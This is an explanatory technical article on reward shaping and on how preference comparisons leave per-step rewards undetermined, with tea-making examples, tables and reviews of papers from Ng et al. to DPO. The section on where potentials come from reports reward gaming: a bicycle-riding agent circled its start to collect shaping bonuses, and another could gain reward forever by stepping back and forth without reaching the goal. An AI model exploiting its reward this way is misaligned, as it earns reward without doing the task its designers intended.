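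Many authors put the constant at the start instead of the end. Subtracting c from every value of Φ leaves its changes along a trajectory the same, and makes Φ equal 0 at every complete trajectory and −c at every start. Either convention works, as long as Φ isn't allowed to vary freely at both the starts and the complete trajectories. If Φ were 5 at the start in one kitchen, 0 at the start in the other, and 0 at every complete trajectory, every return in the first kitchen would fall by 5 relative to those in the second.

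### How many numbers are free

The theorem also gives the size of the ambiguity. Φ can have any value at each history strictly between the start and the end, and different values give different rewards. There is therefore one free parameter for each of these intermediate histories, plus one for the constant. In the tea example, the intermediate histories are A and B, so there are three free parameters, including the constant.

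Counting equations gives the same answer. The tea example has six step rewards and four totals. Each total includes a last-step reward that appears in no other total, so the four equations are independent and leave 6 − 4 = 2 numbers free.

With ten possible continuations at each step and five steps, the numbers are much larger:

| Quantity | Sum | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 | 111,110 |
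| Totals | 10⁵ | 100,000 |
| Free numbers before the constant | 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 | 11,110 |

In general, k continuations per step and T steps leave (kᵀ − k)/(k − 1) free numbers, plus one.

About a tenth of the step rewards are free in this example. The fraction is low because most of the histories counted are complete trajectories, and each has a last-step reward that must balance the sum. The fraction understates the ambiguity, because along any single trajectory the first four rewards can take any values and only the fifth has to adjust. With two actions and twenty steps, there are 2,097,150 step rewards and 1,048,576 totals, which leaves 1,048,574 step rewards free, or about half.

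### Where potentials come from

Researchers first used potentials to speed up learning, and only later to describe what data leave undetermined. When a goal is hard to reach, designers often add extra rewards to guide the agent towards it, which is called reward shaping. The agent may then learn to collect the extra rewards instead of reaching the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and so rode in circles around the starting point.

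In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the agent can accumulate reward forever by repeating them, without reaching the goal. The remedy is to give each position a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, and to replace the bonus with the change in potential. A step back now subtracts an extra 3, so the round trip gives −2, as it would without any bonus.

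Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ depends only on the state. They proved that this addition preserves the optimal policy, essentially because the potentials cancel along the way. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other change can produce a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Their question differs from the one about comparisons. They wanted changes that keep the best policy the same in every environment, while the history-potential theorem describes changes that keep all the returns the same in a single environment.

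Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with suitably chosen estimates of how good each action is.

### The theorem for Markov rewards

Skalse and colleagues applied potential shaping, an idea from reward design, to the question of what data reveal about a reward. Their Theorem 3.7 shows that the exact returns of all possible trajectories determine a Markov reward up to potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every start state, except on transitions that the agent can never reach. Their Theorem 3.9 shows the same for Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories, except that Φ may equal any constant k across the start states, because comparisons are unaffected by a constant added to every return. In both theorems, Φ is 0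 at terminal states.

Only one path leads to a given history, but many can lead to the same state, so the accumulated difference between two rewards might depend on the path taken. Skalse and colleagues therefore compare the returns under the two rewards from a state s onward. For a fixed path to s, the difference over the whole trajectory is k whatever the continuation, and the path always contributes the same part of it. The difference over the rest of the trajectory must therefore be the same for every continuation, and it serves as the potential of s.

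The same calculation works for the tea. After the cup is on the table, the remaining reward is −p or 3 − p, compared with 0 or 3 when p = 0. It is lower by p in both cases, and p is also the value of Φ(A) found by looking back.

A state potential has far less freedom than a history potential because it must give the same value to all histories that end in the same state. The tea has one physical state, so A and B must share a value even if the step number counts as part of the state, and a state potential can only raise or lower p and q together. With two actions, one physical state and twenty steps, a state potential that may vary with the step number has 19 free values before counting the constant, while a history potential has more than a million.

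### Potentials as gradients

The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move against certain forces depends only on the start and end points. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the comparison exact by treating states as points in a network and possible transitions as arrows between them. The return then corresponds to a line integral, which sums a quantity along a path, and the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) corresponds to a gradient.

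They call a reward function conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same start state have the same return. Their Proposition 2 shows that the conservative reward functions are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials. The proposition can be applied to two candidate rewards, r and r′, by taking their difference r′ − r as the reward function. The returns under r and r′ may then differ by a separate constant for each start state, since the definition compares only trajectories with a common start.

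Jenner and colleagues also give an example with the same structure as a tree of histories. The states are the integers, and each step takes the agent one further from zero, so from 0 it can go up forever or down forever. At most one path connects any two states, so every reward function is the gradient of some potential Φ. Yet the two infinite trajectories usually have different returns, because Φ can grow without limit and its discounted value need not shrink to zero as the trajectory goes on. An infinite tree has no complete trajectories whose end values could be compared, so Φ is required to be bounded instead.

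Jenner and colleagues' test for conservative rewards also gives different results for states and histories. It checks whether the two paths in each "diamond", a pair of two-step paths with the same start and the same end, have the same return. With one physical state, AB and BA form a diamond, and the reward fails the test because their returns are 3 and 1. If each history counts as a separate state, AB and BA end in different states, so they don't form a diamond. Jenner and colleagues prove that passing the test is enough in networks where any two transitions from the same state can lead back to a common state one step later. Histories never rejoin, so they don't meet this condition, and every reward passes the test whatever the returns.

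### Potentials that remember

Later work let the potential depend on more than the current state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reviews these extensions. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan added the action in 2003, Devlin and Kudenko added the time step in 2012, and in 2019 Goyal, Niekum and Mooney used a record of how often the agent had taken each action over a period.

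*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) defines a potential that depends on the whole history of visited states. The potential is proportional to the number of human-supplied subgoals the agent has achieved so far. Okudo and Yamada prove that adding changes in this potential to the reward leaves the optimal policy the same, but they do not prove that only such potentials have this effect.

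The proof assumes infinite episodes with discounting. Without that assumption, the totals can change, as in the tea example. Suppose placing the cup is a subgoal, and Φ rises from 0 to 1 the first time it happens. At the end of the episode, Φ is still 1 for AA, AB and BA, but 0 for BB. An evaluator with β = 1 who was indifferent between AA and BB would now prefer AA 73% of the time. Resetting Φ to 0 at the last step restores the original totals.

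Forbes and colleagues study finite episodes and allow the potential to depend on anything, including the full trajectory. Over an episode of N steps, shaping changes the return by γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀, where Φ₀ and Φ_N are the first and last potentials. Earlier work preserved the optimal policy by making the last potential zero. Forbes and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. At every step, the expected change in the return from that step onwards must not depend on the action the agent takes then.

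This condition allows some changes that comparisons would reveal. Suppose the kettle sometimes boils quickly by chance, and every trajectory in which it does gets an extra reward of 1. No policy gains an advantage, because the agent cannot influence how fast the kettle boils. But the extra reward changes the totals of those trajectories, so an evaluator's choices between quick and slow trajectories would change too.

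Forbes and colleagues recommend a method that is, in effect, the table of p and q. They start with an exploration bonus, which usually depends on what the agent has done before. The agent receives the bonus throughout the episode, and the last step subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. In the tea example, p and q are the bonuses for the two possible first actions, and the second step subtracts whichever one the agent received. A more general version subtracts each bonus D steps later, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner.

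Rewards with identical totals can be very different to learn from. Forbes and colleagues tested their method in a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and earns nothing until it gets there. The bonus was larger for places that the agent had visited less often in the same episode. These are the results for one of their three settings, after ten million steps of training:

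| Reward | Totals same as original? | Steps per episode after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no bonus | Yes | 635 (did not learn) |
| Bonus, never taken back | No | 61 |
| Bonus, taken back after 10 steps | Yes | 38 |
| Bonus, taken back after 1 step | Yes | 635 (did not learn) |
| Bonus, taken back at the end | Yes | 636 (did not learn) |

The agent that kept its bonuses learned to reach the goal but took longer than necessary. With three of the four rewards that preserved the original totals, the agent learned nothing useful. Subtracting the average bonus at each step made the last two versions work, again without changing any total, and agents trained on them needed 36 and 52 steps. The ranking changed between settings, and results from one simple environment cannot establish which version is best in general.

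Some rewards preserve the optimal policy but do not meet the condition on end values. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that such rewards exist in every non-trivial environment. In the tea example, adding 1 to the reward for pouring after placing raises AB's total from 3 to 4. AB remains the best trajectory, but the choice probabilities reveal the change.

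### What is published and what follows

The published theorems differ in what the potential may depend on and in how they treat time:

| Source | Potential depends on | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | State | Endless with discounting, or undiscounted with a final state that every policy reaches | Preserves optimal policies, with a converse |
| Skalse and colleagues | State | Endless, discount strictly between 0 and 1 | Exact ambiguity of returns and comparisons |
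| Jenner and colleagues | State | Endless, discount below 1 | Exact form of conservative rewards |
| Okudo and Yamada | Visited states | Endless with discounting | Preserves optimal policies |
| Forbes and colleagues (2024) | Anything, including the trajectory | Finite | Preserves optimal policies under an end condition |

Skalse and colleagues leave non-Markov rewards to future work, but their result extends to finite episodes with history-dependent rewards if each history is treated as a state. The agent then moves from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ, the reward depends only on that move, and complete trajectories become terminal states, where the agent stays forever without further reward. For discounts strictly between 0 and 1, Theorem 3.9 gives the discounted form of the history-potential theorem. Their assumptions don't cover the undiscounted form, which needs the direct proof, but that proof uses the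 same cancellation. The count of free numbers follows from the shape of the tree of histories.

With discounting, the change at each step is γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁), and setting Φ to 0 at the end of every episode is safer. The final term in the discounted sum of these changes is γᵀΦ(h_T), so the same nonzero end value would shift the returns of episodes of different lengths by different amounts.

The shaping term and the return must also use the same discount factor. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the first step's reward means subtracting about 1.11 from the second step's reward to keep the total unchanged. The undiscounted tea rewards with p = 0 and p = −100 both give AB a total of 3. If the same rewards are discounted at 0.9, AB's total is 2.7 with p = 0 and −7.3 with p = −100.

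## Why a total does not fix the reward of each step

The tea rewards with p = 0 and p = −100 explain an evaluator's choices equally well, but a program that learns step rewards from those choices has to output one particular p. A short argument shows that the choices alone cannot have selected it:

1. Choices between complete trajectories depend only on the trajectories' totals.
2. Many different step rewards give the same totals.
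3. A method that outputs one set of step rewards has therefore added a rule of its own.

The rule may be an explicit formula, a penalty in the training objective, or the way a neural network happens to generalise. Methods that use comparisons of whole answers to derive a reward for each word of a language model's answer also need such a rule.

For complete trajectories, Premise 1 is close to true by definition. If an evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, each trajectory has some score, and a history-dependent reward can match any set of scores. This holds even if she cares mostly about how an episode ends or about its worst moment. The premise fails only when the data include more than choices between complete trajectories, such as a remark that the second step was the mistake, or a choice between two unfinished episodes.

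Whether Premise 2 holds depends on which rewards the learner considers. Suppose each action has the same reward at every step, regardless of what came before. The total of AA is then twice the reward for A, and the total of BB is twice the reward for B, so the totals determine both rewards up to the common constant. No reward of this kind fits the tea example, but in a task where one does, the assumption of fixed rewards determines how each total is split among the steps. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the history-potential theorem shows that one number can be chosen freely for every history between the start and the end, so the premise holds in any task with more than one step.

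### Three rules that keep the totals

The simplest rule gives everything at the last step. Two other rules use a forecast. Let V(h) be the total that one expects after history h. The reward for a step is the change in the forecast,

V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁),

and the agent receives V(h₀) at the start. The forecast depends on how the agent will continue. If it acts at random, V is 1 at the start, 1.5 after placing the cup and 0.5 after pouring. If it does as well as possible from each point on, V is 3 at the start, 3 after placing and 1 after pouring.

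| Step | All at the end | Forecast, random play | Forecast, best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| A, then A | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| A, then B | 3 | +1.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| B, then A | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| B, then B | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The rewards in each column add up to the original totals. For example, the sums for AB are 0 + 0 + 3, 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 and 3 + 0 + 0, which all equal 3.

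Where an episode appears to have gone wrong depends on the rule. In BA, the agent pours the tea and then places the cup. If the forecast assumes best play, pouring first gets a reward of −2 and placing the cup gets 0. If it assumes random play, pouring first gets −0.5 and placing the cup gets +0.5. If all the reward is given at the end, pouring first gets 0 and placing the cup gets +1. Someone who reads the learned step rewards as an explanation of the evaluator's judgment will therefore reach a different explanation under each rule, although the judgments are the same.

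### Equal shares

Dividing each total equally among the steps keeps the totals but does not give a history-dependent reward. Each step of AB gets 1.5, each step of BA gets 0.5, and the steps of AA and BB get 0. Placing the cup first then earns 1.5 if the agent pours next and 0 if it places the cup again, so the reward for the first step depends on an action the agent has not yet taken.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) calls a redistribution of reward causal if the expected reward for a step, given the complete episode, is the same as its expected reward given only the episode so far. Equal shares fail this test at the first step of the tea example. An agent could still learn from them after each episode ends, but the history-potential theorem does not cover them.

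One can make equal shares causal by averaging over the possible continuations. If all four trajectories are equally common, placing the cup first gets the average of 0 and 1.5, which is 0.75, and pouring first gets 0.25. The second steps keep their shares. But now the totals are wrong:

| Trajectory | Step rewards | Their sum | Original total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| AB | 0.75, 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
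| BA | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| BB | 0.25, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

AA and BA now tie, although an evaluator with β = 1 prefers BA 73% of the time. Averaging can therefore contradict the evaluator's choices, which the three rules in the earlier table never do.

*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of this averaging that Gangwani, Zhou and Peng proposed in 2020. The reward for an action in a state is the average return of all recorded trajectories that contain that state-action pair. In the tea example, if the reward may depend only on the physical state and the action, A and B get the same reward, because the trajectories containing each action have totals of 0, 3 and 1.

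### A penalty on uneven rewards

Ren and colleagues connect equal shares with the more common approach of fitting step rewards by least squares. In the least-squares method, a model assigns a reward to each step, and training reduces the squared difference between the sum of these rewards and the true total. To save computation in long episodes, they compute the sum from K randomly chosen steps out of T and multiply it by T/K. The estimate is right on average, but it varies with the choice of steps, and the squared error punishes this variation. They prove that the loss for a trajectory with total G is, on average,

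(G − Σ rₜ)² + T² · Var(r) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

where Var(r) is the variance of the step rewards within the trajectory. The left-hand term is the ordinary squared error, and the rest is a penalty on uneven rewards. If K = T, the penalty is zero. If K = 1, it is at its largest, and minimising the loss leads to the averaged equal shares.

For the tea with K = 1, write x and y for the two step rewards of a trajectory. The loss becomes

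(G − x − y)² + (x − y)²

and a history-dependent reward that minimises it has exactly the step rewards in the table above, with the wrong totals. A very small penalty would work differently. The squared error would then keep the totals exact, and the penalty would only choose among the rewards that fit. For trajectories that start with A, the two steps differ by 2p in AA and by 2p − 3 in AB, so the penalty is smallest where (2p)² + (2p − 3)² is smallest, at p = 0.75. The same calculation gives q = 0.25. This is yet another split, in which placing the cup first gets half of what the random-play forecast would give it (1.5, once the first step includes the payment at the start).

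Ren and colleagues use the penalty because the least-squares problem is what they call "ill-posed". There are far fewer totals than steps, and some solutions fit the totals but give the agent little guidance. The penalty was crucial to performance in their experiments on simulated robots. But they assume that the step rewards are Markov, so more trajectories can reduce the ambiguity. With history-dependent rewards, each new trajectory adds at least one unknown step reward along with its total, so more data doesn't help.

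### RUDDER's reason for choosing a forecast

RUDDER is a method for tasks in which the agent receives its reward only at the end. It replaces that reward with changes in a forecast, and the RUDDER paper explains why.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The processes are strictly return-equivalent if each episode also has the same expected return in both. Only the strict condition guarantees identical choices between episodes. For example, if a kettle is equally likely to boil quickly or slowly whatever the policy, adding 1 to the return of quick episodes and subtracting 1 from slow ones leaves every policy's expected return unchanged but changes choices between quick and slow episodes. RUDDER's redistributions satisfy strict return-equivalence, which corresponds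 to the history-potential theorem with c = 0.

Many redistributions preserve the total, so choosing among them requires another criterion. Under one such criterion, a redistribution is optimal if the expected sum of the remaining rewards is zero after every step but the last. In the tea example under random play, the step after A brings +1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, and the step after B brings +0.5 or −0.5, so both averages are zero. If the whole reward comes at the end, the agent can still expect 1.5 after A and 0.5 after B, so the criterion is not met.

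Their Theorem 2 says that the criterion holds exactly when the expected reward for each step is the change in the Q-value, which is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state. If the expected reward after step t is zero, the rewards up to step t must already add up to the expected total, which is the Q-value at step t. Subtracting the same sum for step t − 1 leaves the reward for step t. Conversely, if each reward is the change in the Q-value, the expected later rewards are zero, because a correct forecast can't be expected to rise or fall. The Q-value counts as 0 before the first step, so the reward for that step is its whole Q-value, 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, instead of 1 at the start and then +0.5 or −0.5.

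The theorem assumes that the final state and action determine the expected reward, so in the tea example the state has to record the first action. Even then, an optimal redistribution generally isn't Markov, because it depends on the previous Q-value as well as the current one.

The motive for redistributing reward is faster learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a watch repairer deciding whether a particular brand is worth repairing. The sales price is known, but each repair costs money, and so does the later delivery. If the repairer adds the average delivery cost to each repair cost, no further costs are expected, and the repairer only has to average the repair costs. Similarly, when expected future reward is zero, an agent can estimate an action's value by averaging its immediate reward.

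"Optimal" here describes how easy the rewards are to learn from, not how an evaluator judged each step. The rewards also depend on how the agent behaves, even when the evaluator's choices stay the same. If the agent pours with probability x after placing the cup, the expected total after A is 3x, and this is the reward for placing the cup. It is 1.5 for an agent that acts at random, 2.7 for one that pours 90% of the time, and 3 for one that always pours.

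RUDDER trains an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries a memory from step to step) to predict the final return at every step. The reward for a step is the difference between successive predictions. Since the predictions are imperfect, an extra reward after the episode makes up whatever is missing from the total. Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred differences to two other ways of dividing a prediction among the steps, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use information from later in the episode to score earlier steps.

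One RUDDER experiment shows how much the division of a return among steps can affect learning. An agent makes 20 moves on a 15 × 15 grid, and only the first two affect its return. Moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end. Any other start gives 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better start significantly faster than several forms of potential-based shaping, and its advantage grew exponentially with the delay of the reward. In tests on 52 Atari games, it learned faster than the baseline on 32 and slower on 20. Its final average score was higher on 29 games and lower on 23. The gains were clearest in games with long delays.

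Arjona-Medina and colleagues contrast RUDDER with potential-based shaping, which keeps the late reward and adds to it. A potential that depends on the history can remove this difference. If Φ is the expected return after each unfinished history and 0 at the end, adding the change in Φ at each step to a reward given entirely at the end produces RUDDER's ideal rewards. In practice, the algorithms differ in how they find and use the potential.

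### Can experiments recover the true steps?

To check whether learned step rewards are right, one needs a task in which someone knows the true ones. Early and colleagues built such tasks. In four of them, an agent moves around a square for up to 100 steps and can earn reward in a treasure zone. The visible state is only the agent's position, but the reward also depends on something the position doesn't show:

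- In Timer, the treasure gives −1 per step until step 50 and +1 afterwards.
- In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- In Key, the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key.
- In Charger, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.

The fifth task is a modified version of the game Lunar Lander in which the craft has to land, wait and take off again. The only reward data used to train the models was the total for each trajectory. Early and colleagues then compared both the predicted totals and the predicted step rewards with the true values.

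Two of their models are especially informative together. Both use an LSTM. One predicts only the total, from the network's memory at the end of the trajectory. To get step rewards from it, one applies the same output layer to the memory at each step and takes differences. The other model predicts a reward at every step and adds them up. These are the mean squared errors, averaged over the four navigation tasks:

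| Model | Error on totals | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the total, then takes differences | 4.31 | 26.23 |
| Predicts each step, then adds | 4.89 | 0.085 |

The model with slightly lower error on totals had about 300 times the error on steps. Most of that gap comes from Timer, where its step error was about 102 and varied a lot between runs. Accuracy on totals was also a poor guide to accuracy on steps in Charger, where the model that takes differences had a much lower error on totals than a Markov model without memory (0.69 against 7.78) but a higher step error (0.037 against 0.025).

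The history-potential theorem explains how this can happen. Training compares only the difference-taking model's last prediction with a known total, so the earlier predictions can be anything. They act as a history potential, and their differences are arbitrary step rewards that still add up to the predicted total. RUDDER also takes differences, but it trains the prediction at every step, which pulls the earlier predictions, and therefore the potential, towards the expected return.

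Totals do not determine the reward of each step, even though the model that adds up rewards had low step error. If the true reward in Key had all come at step 100, with the same totals, the training data would have been identical. The same model would have learned the same step rewards, and its step error would have been large. The model did well because its design favours rewards that depend on the current position and a small memory (two numbers in these tasks), and Early and colleagues had written their true rewards in that form. That preference is sensible, and many real rewards may have this form, but the preference comes from the model's designers.

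Early and colleagues also note that more accurate totals don't guarantee more accurate steps. In their clearest example from three simpler data sets, one model had a lower error than another on totals (0.111 versus 0.121) but a higher error on steps (0.026 versus 0.022). These differences are small enough to be chance, so the navigation results are much stronger evidence.

The true step rewards are also not always the best ones to train on. In Timer, agents trained on the learned rewards and the learned memory outperformed agents that had the true rewards and the true timer. Early and colleagues suggest this is because the learned memory was easier to use than a raw count of steps.

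### When the choices fix only a weighted sum

Preference Transformer, a model by Kim and colleagues, scores a clip by a weighted sum of step rewards, Σ wₜrₜ. The reward rₜ can depend only on what has happened so far, while the weight wₜ can depend on the whole clip, including later steps. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards, and even their plain total is uncertain.

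The agent trains on the unweighted rₜ, which the model computes from the most recent steps, up to 100 of them. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in reinforcement learning to future work.

If all the weights were equal, dropping them would only multiply every score by the length of the clip. If they differ, dropping them can change which behaviour is best. The following weights and rewards reproduce every choice probability in the tea example:

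| Trajectory | Weights | Step rewards | Weighted sum | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | Any | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/4, 3/4 | 0, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| BA | 4/5, 1/5 | 0, 5 | 1 | 5 |
| BB | Any | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator prefers AB to BA 88% of the time, and the weighted sums predict this rate exactly. But an agent that maximises the plain sum pours the tea before placing the cup. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the one about p and q, which never changes the totals.

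The agents in Kim and colleagues' experiments still did well, so the learned weights and rewards can't usually be as perverse as these. In their examples from a maze task, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal, the reward rose as the robot approached the goal and fell when it flipped over. The weights spiked at critical moments, such as a decisive turn or the flip. Rewards like these are useful to an agent with or without the weights, but the comparisons don't guarantee that training will find them.

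A further experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the model splits the total among the steps. Kim and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with a script that always chose the clip with more of the task's own reward. This reward is Markov and counts every step equally, so a Markov model has the right form to fit the script's choices. On the mazes, however, agents trained on the Markov model scored 26 on average, against 50 for those trained on Preference Transformer. Kim and colleagues suspect that the transformer's use of history gave the agent better-shaped rewards. But the two models were almost level on the locomotion and manipulation tasks, and other differences between the networks may have contributed to the gap on the mazes.

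### Comparing unfinished episodes

Additional data could settle the split. Suppose evaluators also compare unfinished histories, and judge each by the reward it has earned so far. The three rules then predict different choices. With β = 1, and with any payment at the start counted as earned:

| Rule | "Cup placed" over "tea poured" | "Cup placed, tea poured" over "cup placed" |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0.5 | 0.953 |
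| Forecast, random play | 0.731 | 0.818 |
| Forecast, best play | 0.881 | 0.5 |

The reward for a history's last step is the log-odds of preferring that history to the same history without the step, divided by β. The tea example has seven histories, counting the empty one at the start. Six comparisons are enough to determine all six step rewards if they connect all the histories. If no comparison includes the empty history, one constant remains undetermined, and changing it raises or lowers both first-step rewards by the same amount.

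Skalse and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Markov rewards (Theorem 3.8). If an evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry model and compares all possible trajectory fragments, which can start in any state and last any finite number of steps, the choices determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. These comparisons can detect potential shaping, which comparisons of complete trajectories never can, because a fragment that ends partway through a trajectory gains or loses the potential at its end. In the simplest case, the evaluator compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, and the log-odds of the choice give the step's reward directly.

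Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends on how flexible these comparisons are. Real data sets are more limited. For instance, Kim and colleagues' evaluators compared clips of 100 steps each, so their choices cannot reveal a constant added to every step. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of a minimum or maximum length to future work.

Episodes that stop at varying times can give similar information without any special questions. Early and colleagues' simpler data sets contained sequences of 10 to 20 steps with no marker at the end. If an 11-step sequence has a total of 8, and its first ten steps also occur as a separate sequence with a total of 6, the eleventh step must be worth 2. With enough such data, the totals fix the reward of every step from the eleventh on, but they fix only the sum of the rewards for the first ten.

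### Judging by prospects

All this assumes that people judge an unfinished episode by the reward it has already collected. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that they often don't. For example, a robot that should reach a treasure quickly might get a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows it taking a single step into what looks like a dead end, and another shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. The first clip has the higher reward so far, −1 compared with −2, yet most people would choose the second. A chess player comparing two unfinished games would similarly look at who is likely to win.

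Marklund and Van Roy model this by adding an expected future reward to the reward so far. For a history-dependent reward, the score of an unfinished history is

r(h₁) + … + r(hₜ) + F(hₜ)

where F is what the evaluator expects from the remaining steps. F need not be correct, and it is 0 once the episode is over.

With the extra term F, the scores again leave the history potential undetermined. Let Φ be any potential that is 0 at the start and at every complete trajectory. If we add its change at each step to r and subtract Φ from F, the sum of the rewards up to step t rises by Φ(hₜ) and F falls by the same amount, so every score stays the same. In the tea example, an evaluator who expects the agent to do its best scores "cup placed" as p + (3 − p) = 3 and "tea poured" as q + (1 − q) = 1. Both p and q cancel, so comparing unfinished histories reveals nothing about them. A learner who mistakes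 these scores for reward so far will conclude that placing the cup earned 3 and pouring the tea earned 1. This is the best-play split, which describes the evaluator's forecast.

Some evidence suggests that real comparisons work this way. Marklund and Van Roy point to experiments by Christiano and colleagues in which the learned rewards seemed to express anticipated reward. Kim and colleagues also asked their evaluators, who were the researchers themselves, for something close to a forecast. In the maze task, evaluators were to mark down a clip if the robot was falling or moving away from the goal, even if that robot was closer to the goal than the one in the other clip. The task's own reward is zero everywhere except near the goal, so a learned reward that rises on the way there probably reflects such forecasts.

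Marklund and Van Roy offer a solution for Markov rewards. If the expected future reward depends only on the current state, it cancels when both clips end in the same state. On a 5 × 5 grid, they tested this with two simulated evaluators, one of which wrongly believed that the robot could walk through a wall. Fitting the reward and the forecast of future reward together recovered the same reward from both evaluators, to within 0.1 after about 15,000 comparisons of short clips. Larger forecasts slowed learning considerably, but comparing only clips with the same end state sped it up again.

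The same remedy doesn't work when the reward depends on history. The physical state is the same after placing the cup as it is after pouring the tea, but the best possible total is 3 in one case and 1 in the other. The evaluator's forecast therefore has to depend on the history too. Two different trajectories have different histories even if they end in the same physical state, so their forecasts need not cancel.

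One could instead tell the evaluator that the episode stops at the point shown. The evaluator then has nothing left to forecast, and the choices show how much each stopped episode is worth. If a cup without tea is worth no more to the evaluator than an empty table, then p = 0. But this sets p by asking about new outcomes, and the answers describe the original task only if its episodes can stop there. If they can, an agent also has reason to care about p, because it might be interrupted after one step.

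## Rewards for single tokens in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but evaluators usually compare only finished answers. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the writing as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, an action is the next token, and each transition appends that token to the text. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker, and there is no reward after that.

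These states form the tree of histories that the history-potential theorem describes. Each state contains its whole past, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it. A reward that depends on the current state can therefore depend on everything written so far, which makes every history-dependent reward Markov. The end marker ensures that no complete answer is the beginning of a longer one. The tea example becomes a language with two tokens, A and B, and one prompt whose answers are all two tokens long.

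With 50,000 possible tokens and answers of only three tokens, the history potential has about 2.5 billion free values, so the ambiguity is large. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning a policy from total rewards takes more data than learning it from true step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, provided that the data cover the relevant states and actions. Such coverage is hard to get in text because the last state contains the whole answer, so covering the states means covering the answers.

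### One constant per prompt

Evaluators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant, like each kitchen in the earlier example. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards for complete answers equivalent if

r′(x, y) − r(x, y) = f(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and f is any function of the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, because f(x) cancels in every comparison.

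They also lead to the same policy, even if training includes the penalty α on divergence from a reference policy. Written out in full, the optimal policy under that penalty is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers. (Papers on this method write β for α, but here β is the choice sharpness.) Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every numerator by exp(f(x)/α), and Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. In the tea example with α = 1 and a reference that picks each token half the time, AB's probability of 81% is its numerator, 5.02, divided by the sum of all four, 6.20. Raising all four rewards by 5 multiplies both numbers by 148 and leaves the 81% as it was.

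The constant can still matter during training. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out that without a suitable baseline for each prompt, the training signal can vary so much that learning becomes unstable. The constant also matters when comparing scores across prompts, for example to find the prompts that a model handles worst.

### From choices to token rewards

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids fitting a separate reward model by solving the formula above for the reward:

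r(x, y) = α · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + α · ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO therefore adjusts the language model itself until its log ratios predict the evaluators' choices. This selects the one reward in each equivalence class for which Z(x) = 1. In the tea example, this means subtracting ln 6.20 = 1.825 from every total.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is a sum with one term per token. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues treats each term as the reward of its token:

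r_DPO(h, a) = α · ln(π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h))

Here h is the text so far and a is the next token. To relate this to the original reward r, let V(h) be the best return obtainable from h onwards after subtracting the divergence penalty. V is 0 for a complete answer. For an unfinished one, writing ha for h with a appended,

V(h) = α · ln Σₐ π_ref(a | h) · exp((r(h, a) + V(ha))/α)

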